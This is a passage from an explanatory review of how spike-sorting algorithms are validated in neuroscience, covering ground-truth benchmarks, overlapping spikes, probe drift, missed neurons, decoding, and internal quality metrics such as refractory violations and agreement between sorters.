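Banaie Boroujeni and colleagues questioned an assumption behind the earlier tests. Kilosort4 estimates one movement for each stretch of the probe and applies it to all the neurons there. KIASORT instead tracks each neuron separately and assumes no particular electrode layout.

To show why this might matter, the developers modeled four neurons and moved a virtual probe 50 micrometers along its length and half a micrometer sideways. Even after they corrected the lengthwise movement perfectly, the spike shapes differed from the originals, especially for a neuron with fast spikes.

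For the main test, they simulated recordings in which some neurons drifted by up to 50 micrometers while others nearby stayed still. KIASORT had 5–10% higher precision than Kilosort4 when drift differed strongly between neurons, and found 5–15% more high-quality units. The two performed about equally well with no drift or when all the neurons drifted together. The developers had adjusted Kilosort4's detection threshold and other settings to get its best results.

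They counted a unit as high-quality if its F1 score was above 0.75, which corresponds to an accuracy of only 0.60 as defined earlier. The more important question is how often neighboring neurons really drift so differently. The four-neuron model shows that a small sideways shift can change each neuron's spikes differently, but not that one neuron can move 50 micrometers relative to the probe while its neighbor stays still.

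The order changed on the simulations made for Kilosort4. Kilosort4 found slightly more neurons with a score above 0.8 than KIASORT, which came second. The two were closer with the F1 threshold of 0.75.

Kilosort4, KIASORT and Lupin have each come first on simulations made by their own developers. These wins show that a sorter can handle the problem its developers had in mind, but not how common that problem is in real recordings. KIASORT's second place on a competitor's data is better evidence that it works well in general. None of the three comparisons includes both KIASORT and Lupin. The Allen Institute's pipeline could test both sorters on the same hybrid recordings, but it currently supports only Kilosort2.5, Kilosort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS 2, and its maintainers say that adding another sorter is not entirely straightforward for users.

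## Which errors the known answers exposed

Using ground-truth tests, researchers have traced many sorting errors to overlapping spikes, probe movement, and neurons whose spikes are too small or too rare to stand out. A sorter's overall accuracy doesn't show which of these caused its errors, so researchers have built separate tests for each.

### Overlapping spikes

Harris and colleagues saw error rates rise when many neurons fired together. Because each recording had only one known neuron, they couldn't tell which other neurons' spikes had collided with the known neuron's. Garcia and colleagues therefore used simulations for their 2022 collision benchmark.

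They placed 20 model neurons around a 32-electrode probe and simulated 30 minutes of activity. The neurons fired 5, 10 or 15 times a second, with correlations of 0%, 10% or 20% between them. Five arrangements of the neurons for each of the nine combinations gave 45 recordings. For every pair of neurons, they also calculated how similar the two templates were:

similarity = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (‖Tᵢ‖ ‖Tⱼ‖)

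Here Tᵢ is neuron i's template, written as one list of voltages from all the electrodes. The similarity is close to 1 if two neurons produce nearly the same shape on the same electrodes, and close to 0 if their templates have little in common. The researchers then measured recall at each time lag between the two neurons' spikes, from −2 to 2 milliseconds.

Even when the templates were dissimilar, only the original Kilosort, Kilosort2 and SpyKING CIRCUS reliably found spikes that coincided almost exactly. The two Kilosort versions also did well when the templates were similar, while SpyKING CIRCUS did slightly worse. HerdingSpikes and IronClust, which group spikes by density and have no method for separating overlaps, performed worse overall.

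The successful sorters all use template matching. Pachitariu and colleagues report that Kilosort4's first detection pass misses about half of all spikes, because it accepts only one spike at a time in each neighborhood of the probe. The spikes it finds are enough to learn the templates, and the later matching step can recover the overlapping spikes.

Tridesclous, YASS and Kilosort3 also use template matching, but they still missed many coincident spikes, even between neurons with dissimilar templates. All the sorters did poorly when two templates had opposite signs on the same electrodes, probably because the two spikes partly cancel.

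Firing rate and correlation had little effect on the proportion of overlapping spikes that most sorters found, though YASS got worse at higher rates. The number of missed spikes still grows with the number of overlaps. If a sorter finds 70% of a neuron's overlapping spikes, it misses 60 out of 200, or 300 out of 1,000. All the neurons in a recording had the same average rate and correlation, so the benchmark is a limited guide to sudden population bursts like sharp waves.

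### How lost spikes create false correlations

Neuroscientists often study a pair of neurons with a cross-correlogram, which shows how often one fires at each time lag before or after the other's spikes. The correlogram is flat if the neurons fire independently. In the 2022 benchmark, the correlograms from HDSort, HerdingSpikes and IronClust were off by more than 50% at small lags for pairs with fairly similar templates.

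When spike sorting misses overlapping spikes, the correlogram can dip at zero lag, as Pillow and colleagues found in the retina. Bar-Gad, Ritov and colleagues (2001) showed in *Failure in identification of overlapping spikes from multiple neuron activity* that these losses also distort the correlogram at lags where no spikes overlap. They recorded from the globus pallidus of monkeys, a deep brain region where neurons fire 40 to 100 times a second. Pairs of neurons recorded on different electrodes nearly always have flat correlograms in this region. Pairs recorded on the same electrode had a dip at zero surrounded by a peak a few milliseconds wide, which a researcher could easily mistake for an interaction between neighboring cells.

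The peak also appeared when Bar-Gad and colleagues simulated two independent neurons and deleted every pair of spikes that fell in the same millisecond. Suppose neurons n and m fire with probabilities pₙ and pₘ in each one-millisecond bin. The deletions reduce n's observed firing probability to pₙ(1 − pₘ). The probability of observing a spike from n at a nonzero lag of t bins from an observed spike of m is

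c(t) = (1 − aₙ(t)) (1 − aₘ(t)) pₙ / (1 − pₙ)

where aₙ(t) is the probability that n fires t bins away from one of its own spikes, and aₘ(t) is the same for m. At long lags, a neuron's earlier spikes no longer affect its firing, so aₙ = pₙ and aₘ = pₘ. The formula then gives pₙ(1 − pₘ), which is just n's observed rate. But within the refractory period both aₙ and aₘ are zero, and the formula gives the higher value pₙ / (1 − pₙ).

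This increase has two causes. If the sorter found a spike from m, then n did not fire in that bin, so n is less likely to be in its refractory period a moment later. Also, m cannot fire again immediately, so it cannot hide n's next spike.

For example, if both neurons fire 100 times a second, pₙ and pₘ are 0.1, and the sorter reports 90 spikes a second for each. The correlogram is 90 spikes a second at long lags but rises to 111 at lags within the refractory period, a false peak 23% above the long-lag level.

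Bar-Gad and colleagues calculated the size of this peak for typical firing rates in three brain areas. They assumed that sorting during the experiment misses some spikes that occur within 2 milliseconds of each other, and that sorting afterwards misses some that occur within 1 millisecond.

| Brain area | Observed spikes per second | False peak, sorting during the experiment | False peak, sorting afterwards |
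|---|---|---|---|
| Globus pallidus | 60 | 71% | 35% |
| Subthalamic nucleus | 25 | 19% | 12% |
| Cortex | 5 | 3% | 2% |

The low figures for the cortex are averages over time. Cortical neurons can briefly fire more than 100 times a second, often in synchrony with their neighbors, and the distortion is then much larger.

Lost spikes can also create slow effects. Many neurons in the globus pallidus pause for half a second or more. When such a neuron spikes, it is probably in an active period, so it will hide more of its neighbor's spikes for a while. This creates a shallow trough in the correlogram that lasts up to a few seconds. In another simulation, one neuron fired in an 80-hertz rhythm, and a trace of this rhythm appeared in the observed firing of a second neuron that had no such rhythm. The neuron that hides the spikes may even be one the sorter never identified.

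Better sorting reduces these effects. Researchers can also use the formulas to estimate how large a false peak to expect before they interpret one in their data.

### Drift

Most current sorters correct for drift in two steps. They first use changes in the apparent depth of the spikes to estimate how far the probe moved. They then interpolate, replacing the voltage at each electrode with a weighted average of nearby voltages to approximate what a still probe would have recorded.

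In *A Modular Implementation to Handle and Benchmark Drift Correction*, Garcia, Windolf and colleagues (2024) tested both steps on simulated ten-minute recordings of 256 neurons. They ran Kilosort2.5 on a recording without drift and on drifting versions with the same neurons and spike times. The table shows how many neurons Kilosort2.5 found with an accuracy of at least 0.8.

| Motion | With the best correction method | With Kilosort2.5's own correction |
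|---|---|---|
| None | 165 (no correction) | about the same |
| Slow zigzag of 30 µm, equal along the probe | 118 | 110 |
| Slow zigzag of 12 to 30 µm, depending on depth | 136 | 124 |
| Sudden jumps of up to 40 µm | 107 | 79 |

The best method estimated the motion well, with an average error below 5 micrometers for the slow zigzags. When the researchers supplied the true motion instead, Kilosort2.5 did no better, so the sorting errors had to come mainly from the interpolation. Interpolation averages voltages from several electrodes, which makes the spikes smaller and changes the noise.

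Drift also caused the sorter to split some neurons with large spikes into several units, which greatly reduced accuracy for those neurons. When the researchers used the true spike times to merge the fragments, accuracy recovered for most of them, but accuracy over all neurons remained lower than in the recording without drift.

### Testing one stage at a time

In their 2026 benchmark, Garcia and colleagues tested the stages of sorting separately, using simulated recordings with 500 neurons. Each stage works on the output of the one before, so if a sorter finds fewer neurons when the probe moves, you can't tell from its final score whether detection, clustering or matching failed. Giving the clustering algorithm the true spike times rules out detection errors as the cause, and giving the matching algorithm the true templates rules out clustering errors.

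Given the true spike times and recordings without drift, the best clustering algorithm found 420 of the 500 neurons. All four clustering algorithms did much worse on recordings with drift, even after motion correction. The four matching algorithms also became much less accurate on these recordings, even though they were given the true templates. Drift therefore harms both stages, so better clustering alone would not solve the problem.

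The researchers then examined the matching stage more closely by changing one input at a time:

- On still recordings, templates estimated from the data worked about as well as the true ones. Errors in estimating templates were therefore not a major problem.
- On moving recordings, they tried interpolating the templates instead of the voltages. Templates are less noisy, so this seemed promising, but accuracy was about the same.
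- They then supplied the exact template for every position of the probe, which is impossible in a real experiment. Accuracy improved but stayed below the level for still recordings.

Interpolation therefore explains part of the loss from drift, but not all of it.

Testing components separately can also reveal a good one inside a poor sorter. YASS handled collisions badly in the 2022 benchmark, and its templates were unusually inaccurate. In the 2026 tests, when all four matching algorithms had the true templates, YASS's algorithm, Wobble, handled collisions best. This suggests that another part of YASS caused the problem, although the two benchmarks used different simulations and the 2026 one used a new implementation.

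Later stages may compensate for a weakness in an earlier one. Pachitariu and colleagues switched off parts of Kilosort4 one at a time. Removing either drift correction or template matching made it perform much worse. But it did almost as well as the full version when it applied the same drift correction along the whole probe, even though the simulated drift varied with depth. They think the clustering step may be robust enough to make up for the difference.

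The two groups' results differ on how much drift still reduces sorting accuracy after correction. Kilosort4 still found most of the neurons in its developers' drifting simulations. Both sets of simulations simplify how spikes change shape as the probe moves, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy is lost in real tissue.

For now, the best remedy for drift is to prevent it. Garcia and colleagues recommend a stable rig, slow insertion, and pulling the probe back slightly once it is in place. The 2026 benchmark adds that experimenters should turn off motion correction if the estimated movement is below 10 micrometers, since interpolation can then do more harm than the drift. It also found smaller losses with Neuropixels 2.0, whose electrodes are closer together along the probe.

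### Neurons that the sorter misses

A single electrode cannot separate all the neurons around it because many of them produce spikes of nearly the same size. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* assumes that a neuron 50 micrometers away produces a 60-microvolt spike, and that spike size falls with the square of the distance. Spikes of 70 microvolts would therefore come from neurons about 46 micrometers away. At 300,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, the shell between these two distances contains more than 30 neurons. Their spikes differ in size by at most 10 microvolts, so the sorter has to tell them apart by shape.

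To measure the effect of crowding, the researchers simulated 95 ten-minute recordings from one electrode, with 2 to 20 neurons near it. They built the background from the spikes of many neurons farther away. Three experts sorted the recordings with the program Wave_clus, without knowing the answers. A neuron counted as found if at least half of a unit's spikes came from that neuron and the unit contained at least half of the neuron's spikes. This standard is lenient, since a unit could meet it with an accuracy of only 0.33.

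The experts found nearly every neuron when there were only a few, but they never found more than about 8 to 10, even when 20 were present. A different program, KlustaKwik, gave very similar results. There were fewer than three spurious units on average, so most of the missed neurons had ended up in merged units.

In one recording, an expert accepted a unit that contained the spikes of three neurons. When the sorting program received only the spikes of those three neurons, it separated them correctly, so the merge depended partly on the other neurons in the recording. A test with only a few neurons would not have revealed this error.

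Rarely firing neurons were the easiest to miss. In the most crowded recordings, the experts missed about 80% of the neurons that fired less than once every two seconds, compared with about 50% of the others. The few spikes from a rarely firing neuron tend to be grouped with those of a more active neuron nearby. The simulation kept all the spikes from these neurons at least 3 milliseconds apart, so real recordings with overlapping spikes are probably harder to sort.

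A different sorting program can exceed the limit of 8 to 10 neurons. *Reliable Analysis of Single-Unit Recordings from the Human Brain under Noisy Conditions* describes one that runs the clustering algorithm from Wave_clus repeatedly and selects clusters at several levels of detail. In simulated data, it reliably found more than ten neurons on one electrode, including one that had fired only 73 of the 9,942 spikes.

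More electrodes also help, because neurons with similar spikes on one electrode may look different on another. In the 2026 benchmark, with 384 channels, the clustering algorithms mainly missed neurons with a low SNR, and firing rate mattered much less. Those recordings were also three times as long, so neurons that rarely fired had more time to produce a recognizable cloud. The algorithms received the true spike times, which real sorters don't have. Complete sorters sometimes missed even neurons with large spikes, perhaps because two cells close together had nearly the same template.

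Missing the quiet neurons can distort conclusions about what a brain area does. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* gives an example from the premotor cortex of animals that had to compare the lengths of two stimuli. One neuron fired rarely, but its activity early in the delay between the stimuli carried information about the first one. When a different sorting method merged this neuron with a more active one, much of that information disappeared.

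### When the errors matter

Merges and lost overlaps can invalidate claims about single neurons and pairs, but they often harm decoding less. A decoder uses the activity of many neurons to estimate, for example, what an animal sees or where it is. If a sorter splits a neuron in two, the decoder can still use both units, and merging two neurons loses little if they carry similar information.

*Live Spike Sorting of Large-scale Neural Recordings* shows that a decoder can lose little accuracy when many units are missing. Over ten sessions in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion, sorting during the experiment found 3,956 units, while sorting afterwards found 6,986. Classifiers correctly identified which of twelve directions a pattern was moving in 70.0% of the time with the live units and 72.3% with the units found afterwards, compared with 8.3% by chance.

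Sorting matters more when neighboring neurons carry different information. In the human medial temporal lobe, nearby cells can respond to unrelated people or objects. Rey and colleagues report that sorting there improved the decoding of what a person was looking at by 10% on average, and by up to 50% in some sessions. They also describe a study in which crudely dividing spikes into four groups by size worked almost as well for decoding as expert sorting, and both worked better than no sorting.

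Clusterless decoders skip sorting but still use the shape of each spike. Ghahari and Eden (2025), in *Assessing the Information Content of Individual Spikes in Population-Level Models*, used one to estimate the positions of two rats in a W-shaped maze from tetrode recordings in the hippocampus, where many neurons fire only in certain places. After each spike, the decoder updates its estimate using Bayes' rule:

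f_post(x) ∝ f_prior(x) · L(x)

Here x is the rat's position, and L(x) is the likelihood of the spike if the rat is at x. With sorted data, L(x) is the firing rate of the spike's unit at x, so all the spikes in a unit have the same likelihood function. The clusterless decoder instead uses a joint rate λ(x, m), where m is the height of the spike on each of the four wires. It estimates this rate from where the rat was when earlier spikes of similar heights occurred. It doesn't need to assign spikes to neurons, and it can use spikes that a sorter would discard.

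In an example from one tetrode, the error in position was 32.0 with sorted spikes. It was 29.6 when the clusterless decoder used the same spikes, and 15.9 when it also used the spikes that the sorter had discarded. Most of the improvement therefore came from the discarded spikes. Ghahari and Eden also measured how much each spike reduced the decoder's uncertainty, given the earlier spikes. The discarded spikes accounted for 48% of the total reduction.

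In some recordings, the clusterless decoder improved on the sorted one mainly because it used spikes that sorting had discarded, and in others mainly because it didn't assign spikes to units. When both decoders used the same spikes, the clusterless one was slightly less accurate in two of the data sets.

These results don't show that clusterless decoding beats all sorting. On one tetrode, the sorter discarded 99% of the small spikes and 75% of the large ones, which left few spikes for the sorted decoder. Ghahari and Eden did not test a decoder that kept the leftover spikes as an extra group, or one that used a modern template-matching sorter. They also trained the decoders on every spike except the one they were evaluating. The training data therefore included other spikes from the same burst, fired at almost the same place, which may have favored the more flexible clusterless model.

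A clusterless decoder also can't be used to study individual neurons, because it never identifies them. Good decoding is therefore little evidence that a set of units is correct. Likewise, if a classifier can detect a concept from an SAE's latents, the latents preserve information about that concept, but each latent could still combine several of the features that the artificial network uses, or capture only part of one.

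## Testing internal quality metrics against the known answer

In most experiments nobody knows the true spike times, so neuroscientists judge a sorter's units by internal quality metrics, which they compute from the recording and the sorter's output alone. The big advantage of these metrics over a ground-truth test is that they give a score for every unit in the experiment at hand. But each metric responds to only some errors, so a unit with a good score can still be wrong.

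The choice of metrics and cut-offs greatly affects how many units are kept. The Allen Institute's *Unit Quality Metrics*, a guide to a public collection of Neuropixels recordings from mice, counts 99,180 units that Kilosort2 found in 58 experiments. The default filters keep 40,010 of them.

### What the common metrics measure

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the peak of a unit's average spike with the noise on the electrode where that spike is largest. When the SNR is low, the sorter may have missed spikes or confused them with noise. A high SNR doesn't rule out a merge, because the combined average of two cells with large spikes can also be large. The Allen Institute advises against filtering Neuropixels units by SNR alone. Spikes often spread across a dozen or more electrodes, and drift can change the SNR on one of them while the unit stays equally well isolated.

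Isolation distance and L-ratio measure how well a unit's cloud of points is separated from other spikes. Both use the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the position of a spike, μ is the center of the unit's cloud, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the cloud's size and shape. If a unit has n spikes, its isolation distance is how far an ellipsoid around the center must extend to take in n spikes from outside the unit. L-ratio assumes that the cloud is Gaussian. For each outside spike, it takes the probability that a member of the unit would lie at least that far from the center, and then averages these probabilities. A well-separated unit has a high isolation distance and a low L-ratio.

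These two metrics can reveal a split, because the two halves of one cloud touch. But if a sorter merges two neurons with similar spikes, the combined cloud may lie far from everything else and score well. Drift can lower the isolation distance of a unit that contains no false spikes. Isolation distance also depends on the number of measurements used per spike, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

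Hill, Mehta and Kleinfeld (2011), in *Quality Metrics to Accompany Spike Sorting of Extracellular Signals*, estimate the percentage of false spikes in a unit from the overlap between its cloud and another unit's. They fit a Gaussian to each cloud and use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that each spike in one unit came from the other. For one of their three example units, this gave 2.6% false spikes, while the unit's refractory violations implied 12%. They recommend reporting the larger estimate.

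Amplitude cutoff estimates how many of a neuron's spikes were too small to detect. If spikes are missing below the detection threshold, a histogram of the detected spike sizes stops abruptly there. The Allen Institute estimates the missing lower end of the histogram from its upper end, while Hill and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the histogram. For example, if the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 60 microvolts and a standard deviation of 10, a threshold of 45 microvolts cuts off about 7% of the spikes.

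This works only if the true distribution of spike sizes is symmetric. Spikes shrink during bursts, so a bursting neuron can have many more small spikes than large ones. Drift also distorts the histogram. For 15% of the Allen Institute's units, the histogram peaked at the smallest spike size, so no estimate was possible and the software assigned them 0.5. The metric also leaves out spikes that the sorter lost in overlaps or assigned to another unit.

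Hill and colleagues separately estimate some of the spikes lost to overlap. In their method, each detected spike briefly blocks the detection of another. If other units produce 30 spikes a second and each blocks detection for 1 millisecond, about 3% of a neuron's spikes go undetected. The estimate assumes that the neuron fires independently of the others, so it is too low for neurons that tend to fire together.

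Presence ratio is the share of the recording during which a unit fires. If drift makes a sorter split a neuron halfway through the session, each half has a presence ratio of about 0.5. But a neuron that fires only while the animal runs also scores low, and a unit can still get the top score if the sorter misses every second spike throughout the session.

### The arithmetic of refractory violations

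The most direct check for false spikes uses the refractory period. Suppose a unit has N spikes in a recording of T seconds, and a share f of them comes from a second neuron that fires independently of the first. A violation is a pair of spikes less than τ seconds apart, where τ is no longer than the refractory period. A random train with the same number of spikes would have about N²τ/T such pairs. In the merged unit, two spikes from the same neuron never form one, so only mixed pairs count. A pair chosen at random is mixed with probability 2f(1 − f), which gives

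violations / violations in a random train = 2f(1 − f)

The ratio is 0.18 if 10% of the spikes are false and 0.32 if 20% are. It peaks at 0.5, when each neuron contributes half the spikes, and then falls, so a unit with 90% false spikes has the same ratio as one with 10%. The ratio can exceed 0.5 only if the unit mixes more than two neurons. With k equally active, independent neurons, it is 1 − 1/k.

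Hill and colleagues write the same relationship in terms of the number of violations r:

r = 2(τ_R − τ_C) N² f(1 − f) / T

Here τ_R is the refractory period, and τ_C is the short time after each spike during which the sorter cannot register another. In their example, a unit fires 10 times a second for 1,000 seconds, with τ_R at 3 milliseconds and τ_C at 1 millisecond. If it has 20 violations, about 5% of its spikes are false.

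A contaminated unit that fires rarely can show no violations by chance. A unit with 1,800 spikes in half an hour would average 3.6 pairs of spikes within 2 milliseconds of each other if the spikes came at random times. If 10% of the spikes are false, the expected number of violations is 0.65, and the unit has about a 52% chance of having none. Even the half-and-half merge that Rey and colleagues describe, with about two expected violations, would have none in roughly one case out of six.

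The formula also assumes that both neurons are active at the same times. Two hippocampal cells that fire in different parts of a maze can be merged into one unit without producing any violations. Splits and missed spikes don't produce violations either, because removing spikes from a neuron's train never shortens the intervals between the rest. Many sorters also use this check to decide which units to merge or discard, so a good score from them is weaker evidence than the same score from a sorter that doesn't use spike timing.

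### What a cut-off of 0.5 lets through

The pipeline in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* accepts a unit by default if its violation ratio is below 0.5, its amplitude cutoff is below 0.1 and its presence ratio is above 0.8. The Allen Institute's guide uses the same thresholds, except that the presence ratio must be above 0.9. How strict the 0.5 threshold is depends on the definition of the violation ratio.

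| Definition of the ratio | Formula | Value at 10% false spikes | Two-neuron merges that pass a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| violations divided by those in a random train, as in SpikeForest | 2f(1 − f) | 0.18 | practically all |
| violations per second of the time before and after each spike, divided by the unit's firing rate | f(1 − f) | 0.09 | all |
| rate of false spikes divided by rate of true spikes | f / (1 − f) | 0.11 | those with up to a third false spikes |

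According to the Allen Institute, a value of 0.5 for its ratio means that false spikes occur about half as often as true ones. But it also reports values above 1, which can't come from solving Hill and colleagues' formula, because that formula has no solution when there are more violations than a half-and-half merge would produce. The software therefore probably bases its ratio directly on the number of violations. If so, the cut-off passes practically every merge of two independent neurons and mainly removes units with even more violations, such as mixtures of many cells or units that contain the same spikes twice.

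The Allen Institute calls the cut-off "quite permissive", but a much stricter one would exclude many units, since only 14% of the institute's units have no violations.

### A contaminated unit with a clean-looking gap

People often look at an autocorrelogram, a histogram of the time lags between a unit's own spikes, instead of calculating a ratio. A single neuron's autocorrelogram should have a gap around zero. Harris and colleagues found that this check can be misleading. In one operator's unit for the bursting cell, 43.4% of the spikes were false, yet the counts in the gap looked negligible beside the tall peaks on either side.

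The peaks come from bursts, and their height has little to do with false spikes. Suppose half of a unit's spikes are followed by another spike of the same burst, at lags that vary by about 1 millisecond. The peak is then about 0.5/0.001, or 500 spikes per second. At long lags, where bursts no longer matter, the histogram settles at the unit's average rate, say 5 spikes per second. If the unit is a half-and-half merge of independent neurons, the level in the gap is 2.5 spikes per second, which is 0.5% of the peak but half of the long-run level.

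The gap should be compared with the long-run level, because the formula 2f(1 − f) gives the ratio of the gap's level to the long-run level. Harris and colleagues demonstrated this with an hour of simulated spikes from two bursting cells, each firing 2.5 times a second. The gap looked clean next to the peaks, but its level was about half the long-run level, as the formula predicts. For a unit with 43.4% false spikes, the predicted ratio is 0.49 if those spikes are independent of the neuron's own. In short recordings, or for neurons that fire slowly, the gap may contain too few spikes for this comparison.

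A similar histogram for two different units can reveal that one neuron's spikes have been split between them. If one unit tends to fire a few milliseconds after the other, and its spikes are smaller, the two may contain the early and late spikes of the same bursts. Harris and colleagues warn that two units without this pattern may still be the same cell, because a neuron that never bursts doesn't produce it.

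### How well the metrics predict accuracy

Researchers can test a metric by computing it on recordings with known spike times, and they have begun to test metrics for sparse autoencoders in the same way on artificial data. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* compared three metrics with the true accuracy of units from five sorters, using simulated tetrode recordings and only units with an SNR of at least 5.

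| Sorter | SNR predicts accuracy | Firing rate predicts accuracy | Refractory violations predict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronClust | yes | much less | yes |
| Kilosort | yes | yes | no |
| SpyKING CIRCUS | yes | yes | no |
| Kilosort2 | no | yes | no |
| MountainSort4 | no | yes | no |

So a filter that works for one sorter may be useless for another. The most widely used check for false spikes was informative for only one of the five sorters. One possible reason is that sorters differ in how much they already use spike timing, but the SpikeForest team did not test this.

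Firing rate did best overall, although it doesn't measure errors. A sorter can learn the template of an active neuron from more spikes, which may make that neuron easier to sort. But filtering by firing rate discards quiet neurons, which sorters already tend to miss.

A weighted sum of all three metrics predicted accuracy better than any one of them. Some of that improvement is automatic, since adding predictors to a regression never worsens its fit to the same data. The weights also may not carry over to other recordings. The SpikeForest team warned that the results would depend on the type of recording and the realism of the simulation, and planned to repeat the test on its whole collection.

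Spurious units are harder to identify. In the simulated recording where Kilosort2 returned 147 of them, Buccino and colleagues found that many had a high SNR, so SNR identified them poorly. Kilosort2's filter for refractory violations was worth using because it removed hardly any good units, but nearly two thirds of the spurious units passed it.

Metrics have also differed between sorters in the direction that ground truth would predict. In the hybrid tests of *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, units from Kilosort4 had very slightly more refractory contamination than those from Kilosort2.5, which fits Kilosort4's slightly lower precision on the neurons that both sorters found. More of Kilosort4's units were active throughout the recording, which fits its higher recall.

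### Sorting the same data again

Another approach is to sort the data twice and check whether the same units come back. Barnett, Magland and Greengard (2018), in *Validation of neural spike sorting algorithms without ground-truth information*, developed several such tests that work with any automatic sorter. They match the units of the two runs one to one and compute the stability of each unit k:

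stabilityₖ = 2qₖ / (nₖ + n′ₖ)

Here qₖ is the number of spikes that both runs assign to the unit, and nₖ and n′ₖ are the unit's spike counts in the two runs. This is the F1 score computed against a second run instead of the ground truth.

Rerunning a sorter on the same data reveals little if the sorter always gives the same answer. Barnett and colleagues sorted 6,901 spikes from rat motor cortex with k-means, a clustering algorithm that starts from random centers. When they kept the best of 100 starts, every unit had a stability close to 1, including one whose spikes were so small that it might not be a single neuron.

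They next created a known error by telling the algorithm to find four clusters in data with three clearly separate ones, so it split the largest in half. To measure stability, they sorted two different thirds of the spikes and compared how the two results labeled the remaining third. The false halves had a stability of about 87% with 1,584 spikes, but about 98.5% with 100 times as many, because more data made the algorithm place the false boundary more consistently.

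Disturbing the spikes worked better. For each spike x, Barnett and colleagues picked another spike x′ at random from the same unit and added its deviation from the unit's average w:

x̃ = x + γ(x′ − w)

With γ = 1, this widens every cloud and pushes many spikes across a false boundary. The stability of the two halves fell to about 75% and stayed there with the larger data set. The split neuron's true F1 score was 70%, so the test gave a fair idea of how serious the error was.

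Merges are harder to catch this way. When Barnett and colleagues set the algorithm to find only four units in the full rat data, all four were very stable, although the data clearly contained more spike shapes. They conclude that stability is "necessary but not sufficient for accuracy". The phantom neuron in the earlier example of cells A and B would probably be stable too, because its spikes form a cluster far enough from the other two that a small disturbance would not move them into either one.

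### Agreement between sorters

Different sorters make different mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence than the stability of one sorter. Buccino and colleagues ran six sorters on 15 minutes of a Neuropixels recording from a mouse and counted two units as the same if their agreement score was at least 0.5. Each sorter returned between 187 and 628 units. All six agreed on only 33 units, and at least two agreed on 263. Agreement was similarly low on a second Neuropixels recording and on one from a retina.

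In the simulated recording of 250 neurons, all six sorters agreed on 139 units, which the paper reports as 7% of 1,921. This percentage understates the agreement because 1,921 is the sum of the six sorters' outputs, so a neuron that every sorter found counts six times in the total but only once among the 139. Counting each match six times gives 834 of the 1,921 units, or 43%. The same correction raises the figure for the mouse recording from under 2% to about 10%, which is still low.

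The simulation also showed that nearly every spurious unit was found by only one sorter. Only four of Kilosort2's 147 spurious units matched a unit from another sorter, and no other sorter had more than four such matches. Comparing just two sorters, Kilosort2 and IronClust, correctly identified 96% of the spurious units and 95% of the real ones. Other small combinations did worse because they rejected many real neurons that only one sorter had found.

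This is less certain in real tissue, because the simulated neurons fired independently and the noise was Gaussian. In a real recording, the combined activity of distant cells could lead several sorters to report the same spurious unit.

Evidence from real data is consistent with the simulation but can't confirm it. In *Comparative analysis of spike-sorters in large-scale brainstem recordings*, De Preter, Leimer and colleagues (2024) ran five sorters on recordings from six rats. After they removed units with a low SNR, many refractory violations or few spikes, 671 remained, 487 of them found by only one sorter. Manual curation kept 22% of those 487, compared with 74% of the units found by at least two sorters.

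Agreement between sorters can't reveal an error they share. If two neurons produce nearly the same spike on every electrode, all the sorters may merge them. In the crowded single-electrode simulations described earlier, Wave_clus and KlustaKwik agreed closely even though both missed many neurons.

A match can also hide an error that only one sorter made. If one sorter correctly finds a neuron's 1,000 spikes and another merges them with 400 from a second neuron, the agreement score is 1,000/1,400, or 0.71, which is high enough for the two units to count as a match.

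Requiring sorters to agree also favors neurons that are easy to sort. Buccino and colleagues found that more sorters agreed on neurons with a higher SNR. In their simulation, Kilosort2 was almost perfect even on neurons with small spikes, so a strict consensus rule would discard some of the best sorter's correct results. They suggest that users could instead record how many sorters agree on each unit and inspect the doubtful ones by hand.

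### Human curators and trained classifiers

Researchers often inspect units by hand, but people disagree about units too. Two experts curated Kilosort2's output for Buccino and colleagues' mouse recording by accepting, rejecting, merging or splitting units. Both discarded 174 of the original 446 units, but they agreed on only 64% of the 351 units that at least one of them kept or created. The nine operators in the study by Harris and colleagues had also differed widely.

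The experts' choices matched the consensus fairly well. They kept 85% and 90% of the Kilosort2 units that another sorter had also found, but only 19% and 24% of the rest. This agreement doesn't prove either method right, because people and programs work from the same voltages and can fail to separate the same cells.

De Preter and colleagues have some evidence that does not depend on spike shape. They recorded in a brainstem region that helps control pain, where earlier studies had identified cells that burst, pause or keep firing steadily when an animal withdraws from a painful stimulus. Curators removed about 64% of the units that fit none of these types, but only about 35% of those that fit one. The curators did not use these responses to decide what to remove, so the difference suggests that they removed spurious units more often than real ones.

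Curation also caught duplicate units, which single-unit metrics can miss. All five sorters sometimes reported one neuron as two units with similar spikes at the same times. Each copy can have a high SNR, few violations and a good presence ratio, so the duplicate becomes obvious only when someone compares the two units. But the curators also rejected units that weren't present throughout the recording, and some of these were probably real neurons that drifted out of range.

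Newer tools try to automate these judgments. UnitRefine uses two random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees, to label each unit as noise, a single neuron or a mixture of several. The default pipeline in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* includes UnitRefine and had processed data from 3,126 probes by August 2025. UnitRefine classified more than a million of the resulting units as neural, while just over 700,000 passed the fixed cut-offs.

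Classifiers of this kind usually learn from units that people have curated. They apply the same standard to every recording, whereas two human experts evidently don't. But if the curators regularly accept a certain type of merge, the classifier learns to accept it too. The regression in SpikeForest avoided this problem because its target was each unit's true accuracy.

### Where the metrics help

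Metrics are more reliable for rejecting units than for confirming them. A unit with many refractory violations almost certainly contains false spikes, whichever sorter produced it, unless the sorter detected some spikes twice. A unit that disappears halfway through the session can't be used to compare the session's beginning with its end. In both cases, the scientist learns something about a specific unit that they couldn't learn from a benchmark on other recordings.

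The right threshold for a quality metric depends on the analysis. The Allen Institute recommends an amplitude cutoff of 0.01 or lower for analyses that depend on precise spike timing, although this removes a large share of the units. Comparisons of individual neurons' firing rates need a low limit on refractory-period violations, but even contaminated units may be useful for measuring the total activity of a brain area.

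Hill and colleagues prefer that papers report estimated error rates, rather than state that all units were well isolated, so that readers can judge each claim against those rates. For example, if a neuron seems to change its firing rate by 20% in response to a stimulus, but 20% of the unit's spikes may be false, the effect could come entirely from another cell.

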